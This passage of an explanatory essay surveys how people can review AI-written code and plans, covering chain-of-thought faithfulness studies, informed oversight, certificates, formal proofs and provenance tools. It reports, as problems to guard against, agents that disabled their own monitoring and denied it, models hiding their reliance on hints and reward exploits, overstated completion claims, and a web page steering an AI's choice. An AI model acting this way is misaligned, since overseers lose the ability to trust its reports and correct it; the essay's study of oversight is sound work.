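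A reviewer still has to do the checks that are possible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports results for four models on 50 programming tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an outside test found that it had solved the task in only 44 per cent. Jarmak's rule is that an agent's report can mark work as ready for checking, but only independently observed evidence can mark it as complete. The rule also covers an agent's account of its own actions, since *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes an agent that falsely denied what it had done.

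### Comparing stated reasons with real ones

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text that researchers call a chain of thought. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A as a path. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning:

P → C → A

When reasoning is unfaithful, there is also a shortcut from the prompt (P) straight to the answer (A). The written reasoning may look plausible and agree with the answer, but it no longer represents the computation that produced it. Faithful reasoning must be sufficient (it determines the answer), complete (it includes everything in the prompt that bears on the answer) and necessary (changing it changes the answer). Reasons written to fit a decision, such as a calculation added to justify an inherited speed governor, can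 be sufficient without being necessary.

Researchers usually test whether a model's account of its reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the account mentions it. The best-known experiment is Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al.), which added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful accounts were longer than the faithful ones, so a reviewer can't treat detail as evidence that an account is faithful. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

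Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another language model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

| What the hint told the model about the wrong answer | Answers switched | Share acknowledging the hint |
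|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The remaining hint only changed the order of the options and seldom worked, so Young left it out of the comparison. Overall, models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the switched answers. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and had almost no relation to model size.

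These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, nearly double its 2025 result. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient and the model may have changed. A second method, which searched for keywords before using language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent on the same answers. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. Much of that gap probably comes from answers that mentioned the professor without identifying the professor's opinion as the reason for the choice.

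Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user would read. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers are often short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a reviewer who sees only the final answer may miss an influence that the reasoning reveals.

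The longer text is hard to interpret too. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a model's reasoning mattered. They cut the reasoning off at a given step, let the model continue from there 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is

A = Q − V

where V is the chance of reaching that answer before the step and Q is the chance after it. (A is not the answer here.) In one geometry problem, the model wondered whether it had made an error in the problem setup, and this changed nothing. Later it wondered whether it had misplaced point A, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent. A reader would find it hard to tell which of these steps mattered.

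This was also hard for the language models that Du and colleagues used as judges. The more capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the measurements allowed. Training a model for this task helped a lot when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but much less when the answer was right. The reasoning came from small models working on mathematics, so the results may not apply to a large model's plan for a warehouse.

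Du and colleagues also found that a model's better results came mostly from problems it was already likely to get right at the first step. Turning on the model's extended reasoning raised the share of such responses from 24 to 61 per cent. The researchers describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins, which goes further than the measurement supports. Each of the 50 continuations included its own reasoning, so the result shows that the model could do without the particular steps on the page, but it may still have needed some reasoning.

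*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this more directly by inserting errors into the written reasoning and checking whether they affect what follows. Models sometimes bypassed the reasoning, and how much the reasoning mattered depended on the difficulty of the task.

A reviewer with access to the system can run a similar test without reading its reasoning. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor a model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If the system attributes the 1.4 m/s limit to brakes that give 3 m/s², the reviewer can submit the same request with brakes that give 2 m/s². The stopping formula then allows only about 1.2 m/s. If the system proposes 1.4 m/s again, the braking figure was probably not its reason. Passing the test is weaker evidence for the system's account than failing is against it, because the system may also be responding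 to something nobody thought to change.

### When the reasons matter although the plan checks out

If a reviewer could check everything that mattered about a plan, the system's real reasons would hardly matter. For example, a reviewer can test whether the robot stops in time without knowing why the system chose its speed limit. Review is harder when the system knows about a flaw that the reviewer cannot recognise, which Paul Christiano has described as the informed oversight problem.

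A more capable reviewer may still have this problem. In *Informed oversight*, jessicat (2016) explains that a weaker system, while choosing its output, may think of something that a stronger overseer does not. In one example, the overseer wants a partly filled Sudoku grid that can be completed. The system solves the puzzle and hands over part of its solution. The overseer can find other solutions, but most of them don't match the part it received, so it can't tell whether that part can be completed. The system could show that it can by handing over the whole solution.

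Extra evidence is harder to provide in jessicat's other main example, in which the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If the overseer can't tell which pictures contain one, it has to give them all the same score. Knowing how the maker produced the picture would help, but the overseer would have to trust the maker's account or inspect the process itself.

Plans can have this problem too. Suppose three scanners meet all the robot's requirements, and the AI system recommends one because it read an instruction to do so on a supplier's web page while planning. The scanner passes every test and the plan works, but the warehouse may have paid too much, and the supplier has influenced a decision that should have been the warehouse's. The hint experiments suggest that the system might leave the web page out of its account.

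Knowing the real reason for a choice also helps a reviewer predict the next plan. If the system chose 1.4 m/s because it had seen that figure in plans for other warehouses, it may propose the same speed limit for a site with wet floors. The Ariane 5 engineers similarly reused an assumption that had been true for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5.

Christiano suggested, as a possible remedy, rewarding a system for its explanation as well as its action. The reward would be the overseer's evaluation of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, sees a problem when a good explanation lowers the overseer's evaluation of the action.

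Suppose a plan scores 10 points if its flaw stays hidden and 5 if the system's explanation reveals it. The system gains by revealing the flaw only if the bonus for doing so is more than 5 points. With a bonus of 6, the flawed plan and its honest explanation score 11. A sound plan that scores 9, with a bonus of 1 because there is little to explain, reaches only 10. A bonus large enough to make the system reveal flaws can therefore also lead it to propose a flawed plan over a sound one.

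### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Even a faithful explanation may not help a person decide whether to accept a recommendation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compared 29 experiments in which people made decisions with an AI system's advice and explanations, to see whether the person and the system together did better than either alone.

| Could people use the explanation to verify the answer? | Better together than either alone? | Experiments |
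|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also without explanations | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

Most of the explanations that didn't help showed which features had influenced the system, for example by highlighting words in a review that the system had classified as fake. They described how the system had reached its answer but gave people no way to check whether the answer was right. Explanations often made people trust the system more whether it was right or wrong, and in one study this happened regardless of the explanation's quality. People who read an explanation before forming their own view also tended to anchor on it.

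More trust can improve results when the system is better than the person, but it makes them worse when the system is worse. An experiment in which explanations raise both acceptance and accuracy may therefore show only that people deferred to a good system. For the same reason, acceptance rates are a poor measure of code review.

Fok and Weld use a maze to show how a useful explanation works. The system's answer is that there is a way through, and its explanation is a highlighted path. Anyone can follow the path and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the person solves the maze alone. Suppose the system gives a valid path for a share a of mazes, and the person alone can solve a share h. If the person never misjudges a path and the system's failures are no harder than other mazes, the share they solve together is

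a + (1 − a)h

If the system is right 80 per cent of the time and the person 85 per cent, they can be right 97 per cent of the time together, provided the person can check the system's answers and solve the problems it gets wrong. In a maze, the person can check a proposed path by following it, but a broken path doesn't show that the maze has no way through. To show that, the system could highlight an unbroken wall separating the entrance from the exit.

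Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to such decisions, and they seem to be right about claims concerning the plan or the world. Their theory doesn't cover flaws that no available check can reveal. In those cases, knowing the AI's real reason may be the reviewer's only warning. They also developed the theory to explain existing results, and they decided themselves which explanations allowed verification. The pattern is clear, but five successes are a small basis for a general rule.

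### Training models to write checkable solutions

If people do better with answers they can check, developers could train models to write such answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They aimed to improve legibility, which is how easily a reviewer can follow and check an account.

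The method trains a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that convince a smaller model, the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover to convince it with wrong ones. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, the provers adapt, and the cycle repeats. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every wrong solution, whatever its source.

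Kirchner and colleagues then had people check the solutions under time pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when they assessed solutions from a model trained only to be correct. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, a summary on OpenAI's forum, reports that as training continued, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The drop should worry reviewers, because it shows that similar training can also make wrong solutions more persuasive, and the reviewer of a real plan isn't told which kind of prover wrote it.

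The training also reduced accuracy. The model trained to be checkable got about 60 per cent of the problems right, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver works out the solution, and a translator rewrites it in a checkable form while keeping the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time. A single model trained in the older way was right 22.3 per cent of the time. Kim and Lee note that this model had no space to reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of its poor score.

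They saw that the translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people find them easier to check. A short, orderly solution can still contain an error that is hard to spot.

A translated solution need not show how the solver found its answer. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, which is different from being faithful about the solver's reasons. The translated solution resembles the tidy documents that Parnas and Clements wanted designers to write afterwards. The omission is acceptable in mathematics, where a reader can check each step, but a reviewer could not learn from it why a system preferred one of three suitable scanners.

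This kind of training also relies on problems with known answers, because the verifier has to learn which solutions are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that later work would need few known answers or none. There is no answer key for a new warehouse, and a verifier trained on school mathematics might miss a bad assumption about floors. *Neural Interactive Proofs* reports important theoretical limitations in the training protocol Kirchner and colleagues used.

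### Answers that come with a certificate

A certificate, such as a highlighted path through a maze, is extra output that lets a simple, trusted checker confirm a result without trusting whoever produced it. A test score can show that a model is right 99 per cent of the time, but according to lecture slides from MIT, someone with a single output still has to decide whether to trust it. The slides describe "self-proving" models, which answer a verifier's questions about each output until the verifier accepts or rejects it.

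Some ordinary algorithms produce a certificate with every answer, and computer scientists call them certifying algorithms. Suppose the warehouse has six robots, A to F, and wants to charge them in two shifts. Some pairs share a charger, so they can't be in the same shift. The pairs are A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–F. An AI system answers that two shifts are enough and provides this certificate:

| Early shift | Late shift |
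|---|---|
| A, C, E | B, D, F |

A reviewer checks it by confirming that each of the five pairs has one robot in each shift. The check doesn't depend on whether the system calculated the shifts, guessed them or copied them from another warehouse.

Now suppose A and E also share a charger. The system reports that two shifts are no longer enough. A failed attempt to divide the robots would not prove this, so the system gives the loop A–B–C–D–E–A as its certificate. Each robot in the loop shares a charger with the next. If A charges early, B has to charge late, C early, D late and E early, but E can't be in the same shift as A. The same conflict arises in any loop with an odd number of robots, so the reviewer only has to confirm that the five links exist and that the number of robots in the loop is odd.

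The robots and their shared chargers form a graph. A graph can be divided in this way, which makes it bipartite, exactly when it has no odd loop, so an algorithm can always provide one certificate or the other. The algorithm puts one robot in the early shift, every robot that shares a charger with it in the late shift, and so on. If some robots have no chain of shared chargers to the rest, it starts again with one of them. If two robots that share a charger end up in the same shift, it traces both back to the robot where their chains meet, which gives an odd loop. The checker is simpler than the algorithm, so there is less that could be wrong with it.

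Certificates save more work when answers are hard to find. With three shifts instead of two, finding a suitable division may take time that grows exponentially with the number of robots, as Fok and Weld explain. Checking a proposed division still takes a single pass through the pairs. But nobody knows of a short certificate that works in every case where three shifts are not enough, so a system might be right that the task is impossible and have no quick way to show it.

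The certificate for two shifts also covers only the listed pairs of robots. If the list omits a pair that shares a charger, the certificate still passes, whether or not the shifts work. They work if the missing pair is A and F, because A charges early and F charges late, but not if it is A and C, because both charge early.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

For more general claims, the certificate can be a formal proof. The author writes the claim and every step of the argument in the precise language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. AI systems produced machine-checked proofs in 2026. A reader can accept that such a proof is valid without following the argument or trusting the system that wrote it.

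A formal claim about the robot might be that, for every speed v from 0 to 1.4 m/s, every reaction time t from 0 to 0.1 s and every braking rate a of at least 3 m/s²,

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ 0.5

The left side grows as v or t grows and shrinks as a grows, so its largest value is 0.467, at v = 1.4, t = 0.1 and a = 3. A checker would accept this proof, and the arithmetic would need no further review.

The robot would still overshoot on a wet floor, because the claim covers only braking rates of 3 m/s² or more. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the checker confirms that the requirement (R) follows from the assumptions about the world (W) and the specification (S). It can't establish whether W is true or whether R is what people at the site wanted. It would also accept a proof from contradictory assumptions, which can be used to prove anything. A reviewer therefore has to read the claim and its assumptions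 closely, even if nobody reads the proof.

Murphy, Babikian and Chechik (2026), in *Abductive Vibe Coding*, propose a way to divide the checking of AI-written programs between software and people. They treat the AI system as entirely untrustworthy. The system proposes a set of claims which, if true, would show that its program meets the request. It breaks these into smaller claims until software or a person could check each one directly. Software then tests which claims follow from others and which it can confirm from the program. The remaining claims go on a checklist for the user, and if they all hold, the program is adequate.

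Their example is a program that looks for suspicious bank accounts and gives reasons for its decisions. One requirement is that the reasons must not be speculative or accusatory, and no formal language defines those terms. In its argument, the AI system lists the seven sentences the program can use as reasons. Software can confirm that the list is complete, so the user only has to read those sentences instead of searching the code. Other items take more expertise to judge, such as whether the program's risk weights reflect good practice against money laundering.

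The checklist also includes the step from the user's request to its formal version. In the example, the user requests an integer risk score, but the formal version allows any real number, and the sample program rounds its score to two decimal places. Software could confirm that the program meets the formal version even though the program's output can violate the original requirement.

A user who compared the two sentences could find this mismatch in a minute. Murphy and colleagues are still developing their method and have not yet tested whether users make such comparisons or just tick the item. They began from the premise that people reviewing a plain-language explanation have an incentive to accept it, since rejecting it may mean doing some of the programming themselves. A shorter checklist reduces the work, but the user would still have that incentive when deciding whether the formal version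 matches the request.

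## How are the reasons behind AI-written code being recorded?

People review AI proposals most often in software, and the workload is growing. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI-generated changes needed more rounds of review than human-written ones. Even before AI, reviewers often lacked the reasons for a change. Coding agents can make this worse, because a programmer may settle many design questions in conversation with the agent and then share only the code.

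Suppose a programmer asks an agent to set a warehouse robot's top speed, and the agent suggests 1.5, 1.4 or 1.2 m/s. The programmer mentions that the site washes its floors at night and types "go with the second option". The reviewer receives one new line of code, which sets the limit to 1.4 m/s. The reason for that limit is written down only in the programmer's chat history.

### Linking a line of code to a conversation

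*Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that keeps such conversations with the code. It stores them in units called Tasklets, each containing the prompt that made the agent change the code, the planning prompts before it, the agent's replies and the resulting edits. Tracybot saves hidden copies of the files just before and just after the agent edits them, so it can separate the agent's changes from the programmer's. When the programmer commits the code, the tool attaches a note that points to these copies. A reviewer can then click a line to read the Tasklet that produced it and any earlier Tasklets that changed it.

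Other tools link lines to larger or smaller units. Git AI and Cursor Blame link a line to a whole session with the agent, which may cover several unrelated tasks, and show a summary. PromptTrace links it to a single prompt, which may contain only the words "go ahead". A Tasklet falls between the two, but Tracybot sometimes has to estimate where it begins. With two of the three agents Tracybot supports, a Tasklet includes at most five earlier prompts. If the programmer mentioned the floor-washing ten prompts before the change, the Tasklet could omit it.

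Tracybot can also turn a Tasklet into a decision record. It fills in the date, the conversation, the options the agent offered and the one the programmer chose. The programmer still has to write the reasons and the consequences, which people have the least incentive to write. Tracybot marks a decision "accepted" once the programmer commits the code and "superseded" when none of its lines remain. If the warehouse's cleaning hours changed, the line would stay in place and the record would still be marked "accepted".

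The evaluation collected opinions of Tracybot from people who did not use it themselves. Seven saw a demonstration and discussed it. Another 24, most of them with two years' professional experience or less, judged screenshots. Of those 24, 21 gave a rating of at least 4 out of 6 when asked whether a Tasklet clearly represented the developer's intent. Albu and colleagues suggest that future studies have developers review agent-written changes with and without Tracybot.

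### What reviewers do with a prompt

Albu and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), as one reason to keep prompts. In the study, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage was labelled for only some participants, so the researchers could separate the label's effect from the code's.

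Participants looked longer at labelled passages. They spent about 5 seconds more than the usual 15 on one six-line passage, and 15 seconds (60 per cent) more on a more complex passage of 25 lines. Many said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the jumps their eyes made between words were no shorter, which the researchers take to mean that they read it in no more detail. The extra time may still have been useful, since an earlier study that Khojah and colleagues cite found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs.

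Fourteen participants reported using the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement and compared the code with it. Seven read it first as documentation, to learn what the code was for, and two did both. The first group were following a trace link backward from the code to the requirement, and one of them asked the author whether a mismatch was intended. This check can reveal that an agent misunderstood its instructions, but not that the programmer asked for the wrong thing.

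A game developer in the study explained why recorded reasons might matter more for AI-written code. When a colleague writes strangely complex code, the developer assumes there was probably a reason for the effort, but does not assume the same of an AI system.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found. The prompt and the AI label always appeared together, so the study can't separate their effects. Jarmak warns that reviewers may stop noticing the label as AI writes more of the code and nearly every change has one.

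### Agreeing on the design first

With specification-first tools, the agent records requirements, a design and a list of tasks in linked files, which the programmer can correct before the agent starts writing code. For the robot, the files might link the half-metre rule to the speed limit, and the speed limit to a task for setting the governor. The files would mention the dry floor only if the agent or the programmer thought to include it.

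Kasibatla and colleagues give the example of Amazon's Kiro, whose agent writes and maintains design documents for developers to review alongside the code. They cite studies in which programmers struggled to check an agent's code against its plan and lost track of their own decisions in long prose, especially after several revisions.

The Aporia system breaks a plan into separate decisions. The programmer enters a goal, and the agent responds with yes-or-no questions, giving arguments for each answer and links to relevant code. The programmer's answers go into an editable list called the Decision Bank. For each decision, the agent writes tests that the finished program should pass. The programmer can also add decisions that the agent didn't ask about.

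Kasibatla and colleagues compared Aporia with Claude Code, an agent that used the same underlying model but wrote its plans as ordinary text. Fourteen programmers did one task with each tool on a website for managing conference submissions. In one task, they had to decide who could see which details of a paper. They then described the rules they had put in place without looking at the code, and the researchers checked these descriptions against the programs. With Aporia, 4.7 per cent of the described rules did not match the code, compared with 12.1 per cent with Claude Code. For example, one participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the program let them open the paper itself.

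This is useful evidence about review, because people who misunderstand what a program does will struggle to judge it. It also suggests a weakness in plans written as prose. One participant, trying to describe the Claude Code version, admitted to not having been careful enough when approving the plan. But the participants had made the decisions themselves, and the study doesn't show how much the list would help an independent reviewer who hadn't answered the questions. Aporia's designers also ran the comparison, and they deliberately chose tasks that required many decisions.

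Participants used the short list of decisions much more than the tests. Eleven of the 14 said they did not always engage with either tool's tests. One participant also admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of Aporia's questions, and a reviewer could not tell those answers from carefully considered ones.

Aporia can record only decisions that a test of the program can check. It could record "drive no faster than 1.4 m/s", but not "the floor is dry", because that describes the warehouse rather than the program. To include it, the programmer would have to turn it into a rule for the program's behaviour, such as not driving when a sensor detects water.

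### Giving each piece of code an owner

Unlike Aporia, where a person makes the decisions, *AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) leaves the planning to AI models but requires stricter records. Before any code is written, one model divides the task into subgoals and gives each a permanent ID and a contract. Much like an interface control document, the contract sets out the form of the inputs and outputs, what must be true before the code runs and what the code guarantees afterwards. Other models then write the code, and each piece belongs to exactly one subgoal.

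When a test fails, the system applies fixed rules to the evidence to identify which subgoals are probably responsible. It declares which part of the program it may change and rewrites only that part. It then reruns all its development tests, keeps the repair only if the results improve and otherwise restores the old version. If the evidence doesn't clearly implicate one part, the system attempts no repair. A reviewer can look up each attempt, the evidence for it and the outcome.

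With AuditCoder, every piece of code has an owner, but an unnecessary feature can have one too. The robot's fast mode might belong to a subgoal called "control the speed", so a search for unowned code would not find it.

AuditCoder solved 89.0 and 89.5 per cent of 200 programming problems with two different models, slightly more than the 87.0 and 88.5 per cent solved by the best of three rival systems. In an audit of one set of results, 97.25 per cent of the lowest-level records had every required field filled in. Huang and colleagues point out that this measures completeness, not correctness. By that measure, the Nimrod hazard that the project team wrongly marked "Tolerable" would have counted as complete.

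They also planted one fault in each of 100 working programs. AuditCoder chose a part to repair in 93 of them, and people who inspected its choices found that 88 included the subgoal responsible for the fault. This is good evidence that the records usually lead to the faulty part of the program. But the records did not make the repairs more successful. AuditCoder fixed 85 of the faults, while two of the rival systems fixed 86 and 87 in their own versions of the programs.

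A repair limited to a few subgoals could still leave the reviewer with a lot of changed code to read. When AuditCoder repaired programs that had failed without a planted fault, it could change an average of 22 per cent of the subgoals, but successful repairs changed about 56 per cent of the lines in the final programs. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the records helped people review the code.

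### Recording the test that caused a change

Code can also look the way it does because an earlier version failed a test. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI models write a program and tests for it. When a test fails, a model explains the cause and revises the code. For every piece of code that changes, the system stores the test's name and output, the round of testing and the model's explanation. It also keeps the old versions, so a reviewer can reconstruct the program as it was after any round.

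Suppose the agent first sets the robot's limit to 1.5 m/s. The stopping test measures 0.525 m and fails, so the agent lowers the limit to 1.4 m/s. The record would show why 1.5 m/s was too fast. The system copies the failure message directly from the test, so the model cannot misreport it. But the model writes the explanation itself, and that explanation may not reflect its actual reasons. The record would still omit the wet floor unless one of the tests included it.

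On 30 small programming tasks, an average of 30 per cent of the pieces of code had a record of this kind. A higher percentage would not necessarily be better, because code that is right the first time has no failures to record. Some of the AI-written tests also had the wrong expected answer. If an agent changed correct code to pass such a test, the record would contain a precise reason for a mistake. Alssadi and colleagues argue that these histories help auditors and new developers, but they did not test this with either group.

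### Comparing the records

Abductive Vibe Coding starts from finished code. An AI system argues that its program is adequate and gives the user a checklist of items to confirm. A user who doubts one item can trace which parts of the argument depend on it. Some items could take a lot of work to check. In Murphy and colleagues' example, the user has to confirm that a separate knowledge base makes appropriate allowances for circumstances that might explain suspicious activity, which would mean examining the knowledge base as well as the program.

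| System | When is the record made? | Who writes it? | What can software check? | What did the evaluation measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracybot | During the work; decision records afterwards | Programmer and agent; the developer adds reasons | Which conversation produced a line | Opinions of a demonstration and screenshots |
| Aporia | Mostly before the code | The agent asks and the programmer decides | Whether the program passes each decision's tests | How well programmers described their own programs |
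| AuditCoder | Before and during the work | AI models, with fixed rules for repairs | Whether records are complete and repairs follow the rules | Problems solved, complete records and faults located |
| TraceCoder | During testing | Software stores the failure and a model explains it | Which failed test led to a change | How much of the code had a record |
| Abductive Vibe Coding | After the code | An AI model | Some claims and steps of the argument | Nothing yet |

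None of these evaluations measured whether reviewers found more faults. A future trial should count serious faults separately, because Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistance led reviewers to raise more minor issues but no more serious ones.

The advantage of records made during the work is that nobody can have invented a Tasklet or a failed test afterwards to justify the finished code. But software can confirm only that the conversation took place or that the test failed, so a person still has to judge whether the reason was good.

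### What developers say they want

Many developers like the idea of keeping these records. In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) turned survey answers from 860 Microsoft developers into 35 guidelines for using AI responsibly. About a year later, they asked 258 other developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and Pfizer to rate the guidelines for their kinds of work.

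One guideline is that developers should use AI to explore alternative designs and demand that it "maintain provenance of design decisions", or record where each decision came from. Among respondents who gave a definite answer, 95 per cent wanted to adopt it. Another guideline requires anything AI produces from a reviewed design, such as an implementation plan, to be traceable to its sources, and 94 per cent wanted to adopt it. A rule that AI should clearly mark its contributions was less popular, at 81 per cent.

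Choudhuri and colleagues list four ways in which developers would apply the guideline on design decisions: brainstorming with AI, comparing several options, refining a draft and having AI criticise it, but none of these is a method for recording where a decision came from. About 8 per cent of the Microsoft developers invited to rate the guidelines responded, and those who did may have had stronger views on AI than their colleagues.

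### When there is too much to read

Keeping every conversation could overwhelm the reviewer. If a change has 40 Tasklets and each takes three minutes to read, the reviewer needs two hours of reading before looking at the code. Jarmak argues that when a change is large and its tests are weak, a longer account of the agent's reasoning gives the reviewer more to read but no new way to check anything. Approving the change then becomes much easier than verifying it. Parnas and Weiss made the same complaint about the piles of documents that reviewers received in conventional design reviews.

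One approach is to show the record only on request. Khojah and colleagues recommend storing prompts separately from the code, where reviewers can open them if needed. Tracybot shows one Tasklet at a time in a separate tab. Albu and colleagues prefer the full conversation to a summary, because a summary leaves out the rejected options and the reasons for the choice.

Kasibatla and colleagues favour a short list that people can read at a glance. Five of their participants found Claude Code's chat history harder to understand than the Decision Bank. But a list can leave out a fact the reviewer needs, so Jarmak wants reviewers to be able to see what was omitted and inspect the rule for choosing what to include. Jarmak judges an explanation by what it lets reviewers check that was previously unavailable or impractical to check.

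Showing conversations on request works well when a line looks suspicious. But the line that sets the robot's limit to 1.4 looks ordinary, so a reviewer has no particular reason to click on it and find the remark about washing the floors. The short list that every reviewer reads therefore has to include the assumption that the floor is dry. The full conversation is more useful for checking that entry, since it shows that the programmer was relying on the floors being washed only at night.

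## What would an AI system have to submit with a plan for review to work?

A reviewer can usually reject a coding agent's work before anyone runs it. Other agents act directly on equipment, money or somebody else's computers, so a reviewer has to judge their plans before the first step. In 2023 Eric Drexler, of the University of Oxford, described what he called the open agency model for organising such work. Several AI systems propose plans for a goal, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget. Further systems monitor the results and guide revisions.

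Drexler contrasted this with a single agent that both plans and acts, and whose plans may in effect be secret. In an open agency, a plan has to pass from the system that proposed it to the systems that evaluate it and carry it out, so people can inspect it on the way. He accepted a single agent for narrow tasks such as driving a car. For jobs like building a factory or developing a drug, he thought merging planning, decisions, reporting and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks.

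Drexler thinks understanding a proposal is more important than understanding the process that produced it. He would let the models developing a proposal exchange messages that people can't read, because even human designers need more than natural language. But the proposal itself has to call for concrete actions, and he calls poorly explained plans "good candidates for rejection".

A plan can be concrete but impossible to review. "Stop the pumps at midnight and restart them at 5 a.m." is a clear instruction to a pump controller, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether the town will run out of water. Drexler's essay doesn't specify what a good explanation contains.

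### Nine obligations

Earlier failures suggest an AI system should have to provide nine things. In this table, "practice" means engineers already do something similar, and "new" means the obligation is a proposal for AI agents.

| Obligation | A failure it answers | Test of compliance | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and authority for each step | Ariane 5 kept running an alignment function it did not need | Pick a step and trace it to a goal and to someone entitled to order it | Goals: practice. Authority for each step: new |
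| Assumptions, with their limits of validity | Ariane 5's engineers relied on a velocity limit that held only for Ariane 4 | Pick a figure and find its source and the conditions under which it holds | Practice |
| Alternatives rejected | The reasons for the robot's 1.4 m/s limit would also have allowed 1.3 m/s | Ask which rejected options the stated reasons would allow | Practice |
| Systems touched, permissions and side effects | Nobody told Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators that engineers had dropped the daily flip | Compare the list with the permissions the agent actually holds | Interfaces: practice. Permissions for each plan: new |
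| Evidence the reviewer can rerun | Mars Polar Lander's reviewers accepted the contractor's description of its tests | Repeat the analysis from the original measurements | Practice |
| Uncertainty, and conditions for stopping or undoing the plan | Mars Climate Orbiter's team had not prepared an emergency manoeuvre | Disconnect the agent in a rehearsal and see whether the plan stops safely | Practice |
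| A guarantee that the plan executed is the plan approved | Boeing changed MCAS without updating some certification documents | Alter the plan after approval and try to run it | Change control: practice. Automatic refusal: new |
| Records the proposer cannot alter | OpenAI agents disabled their own monitoring, and one denied it | Try to edit a record using the agent's own login | New |
| A size the reviewer can handle | QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports | Plant an error and see whether a reviewer finds it in the time allowed | Practice |

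The new items are already used elsewhere. Computer security staff have long used permission lists and protected logs, but not usually as part of a case for approving a single plan. No experiment seems to have tested the whole list.

### A plan to stop the pumps

Suppose an AI agent at a water utility wants to save money on a night when electricity is expensive. It proposes to stop the pumps that fill a town's tank from midnight to 5 a.m. The utility requires four hours' supply to remain in the tank. The agent submits this:

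| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Save electricity while keeping four hours' supply in the tank |
| Authority | The night operator may order the pumps to stop |
| Assumption 1 | The tank holds 6,000 m³ at midnight (level sensor) |
| Assumption 2 | The town uses 500 m³/h (flow meter, last 30 nights; valid from midnight to 5 a.m.) |
| Alternative rejected | Leave the pumps running, which saves nothing |
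| Systems touched | Three pumps and their controller |
| Evidence | Left at 5 a.m.: 6,000 − 5 × 500 = 3,500 m³. Needed: 4 × 500 = 2,000 m³ |
| Stopping and undoing | Restart the pumps at 5 a.m. |

The plan seems to leave a margin of 1,500 m³. But by 5 a.m. the town is about to wake up, and demand at the morning peak is 900 m³/h. Four hours at that rate takes

4 × 900 = 3,600 m³

so the tank is 100 m³ short. It would run dry after about 3 hours 53 minutes.

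Assumption 2 exposes the fault because it includes the hours for which its figure is valid. The figure of 500 m³/h is valid only until 5 a.m., but the reserve is for the hours after that. A reviewer can notice this by comparing the two times, without knowing anything about pumps. If the entry had been just "the town uses 500 m³/h", the reviewer would have had to think of the morning peak unprompted.

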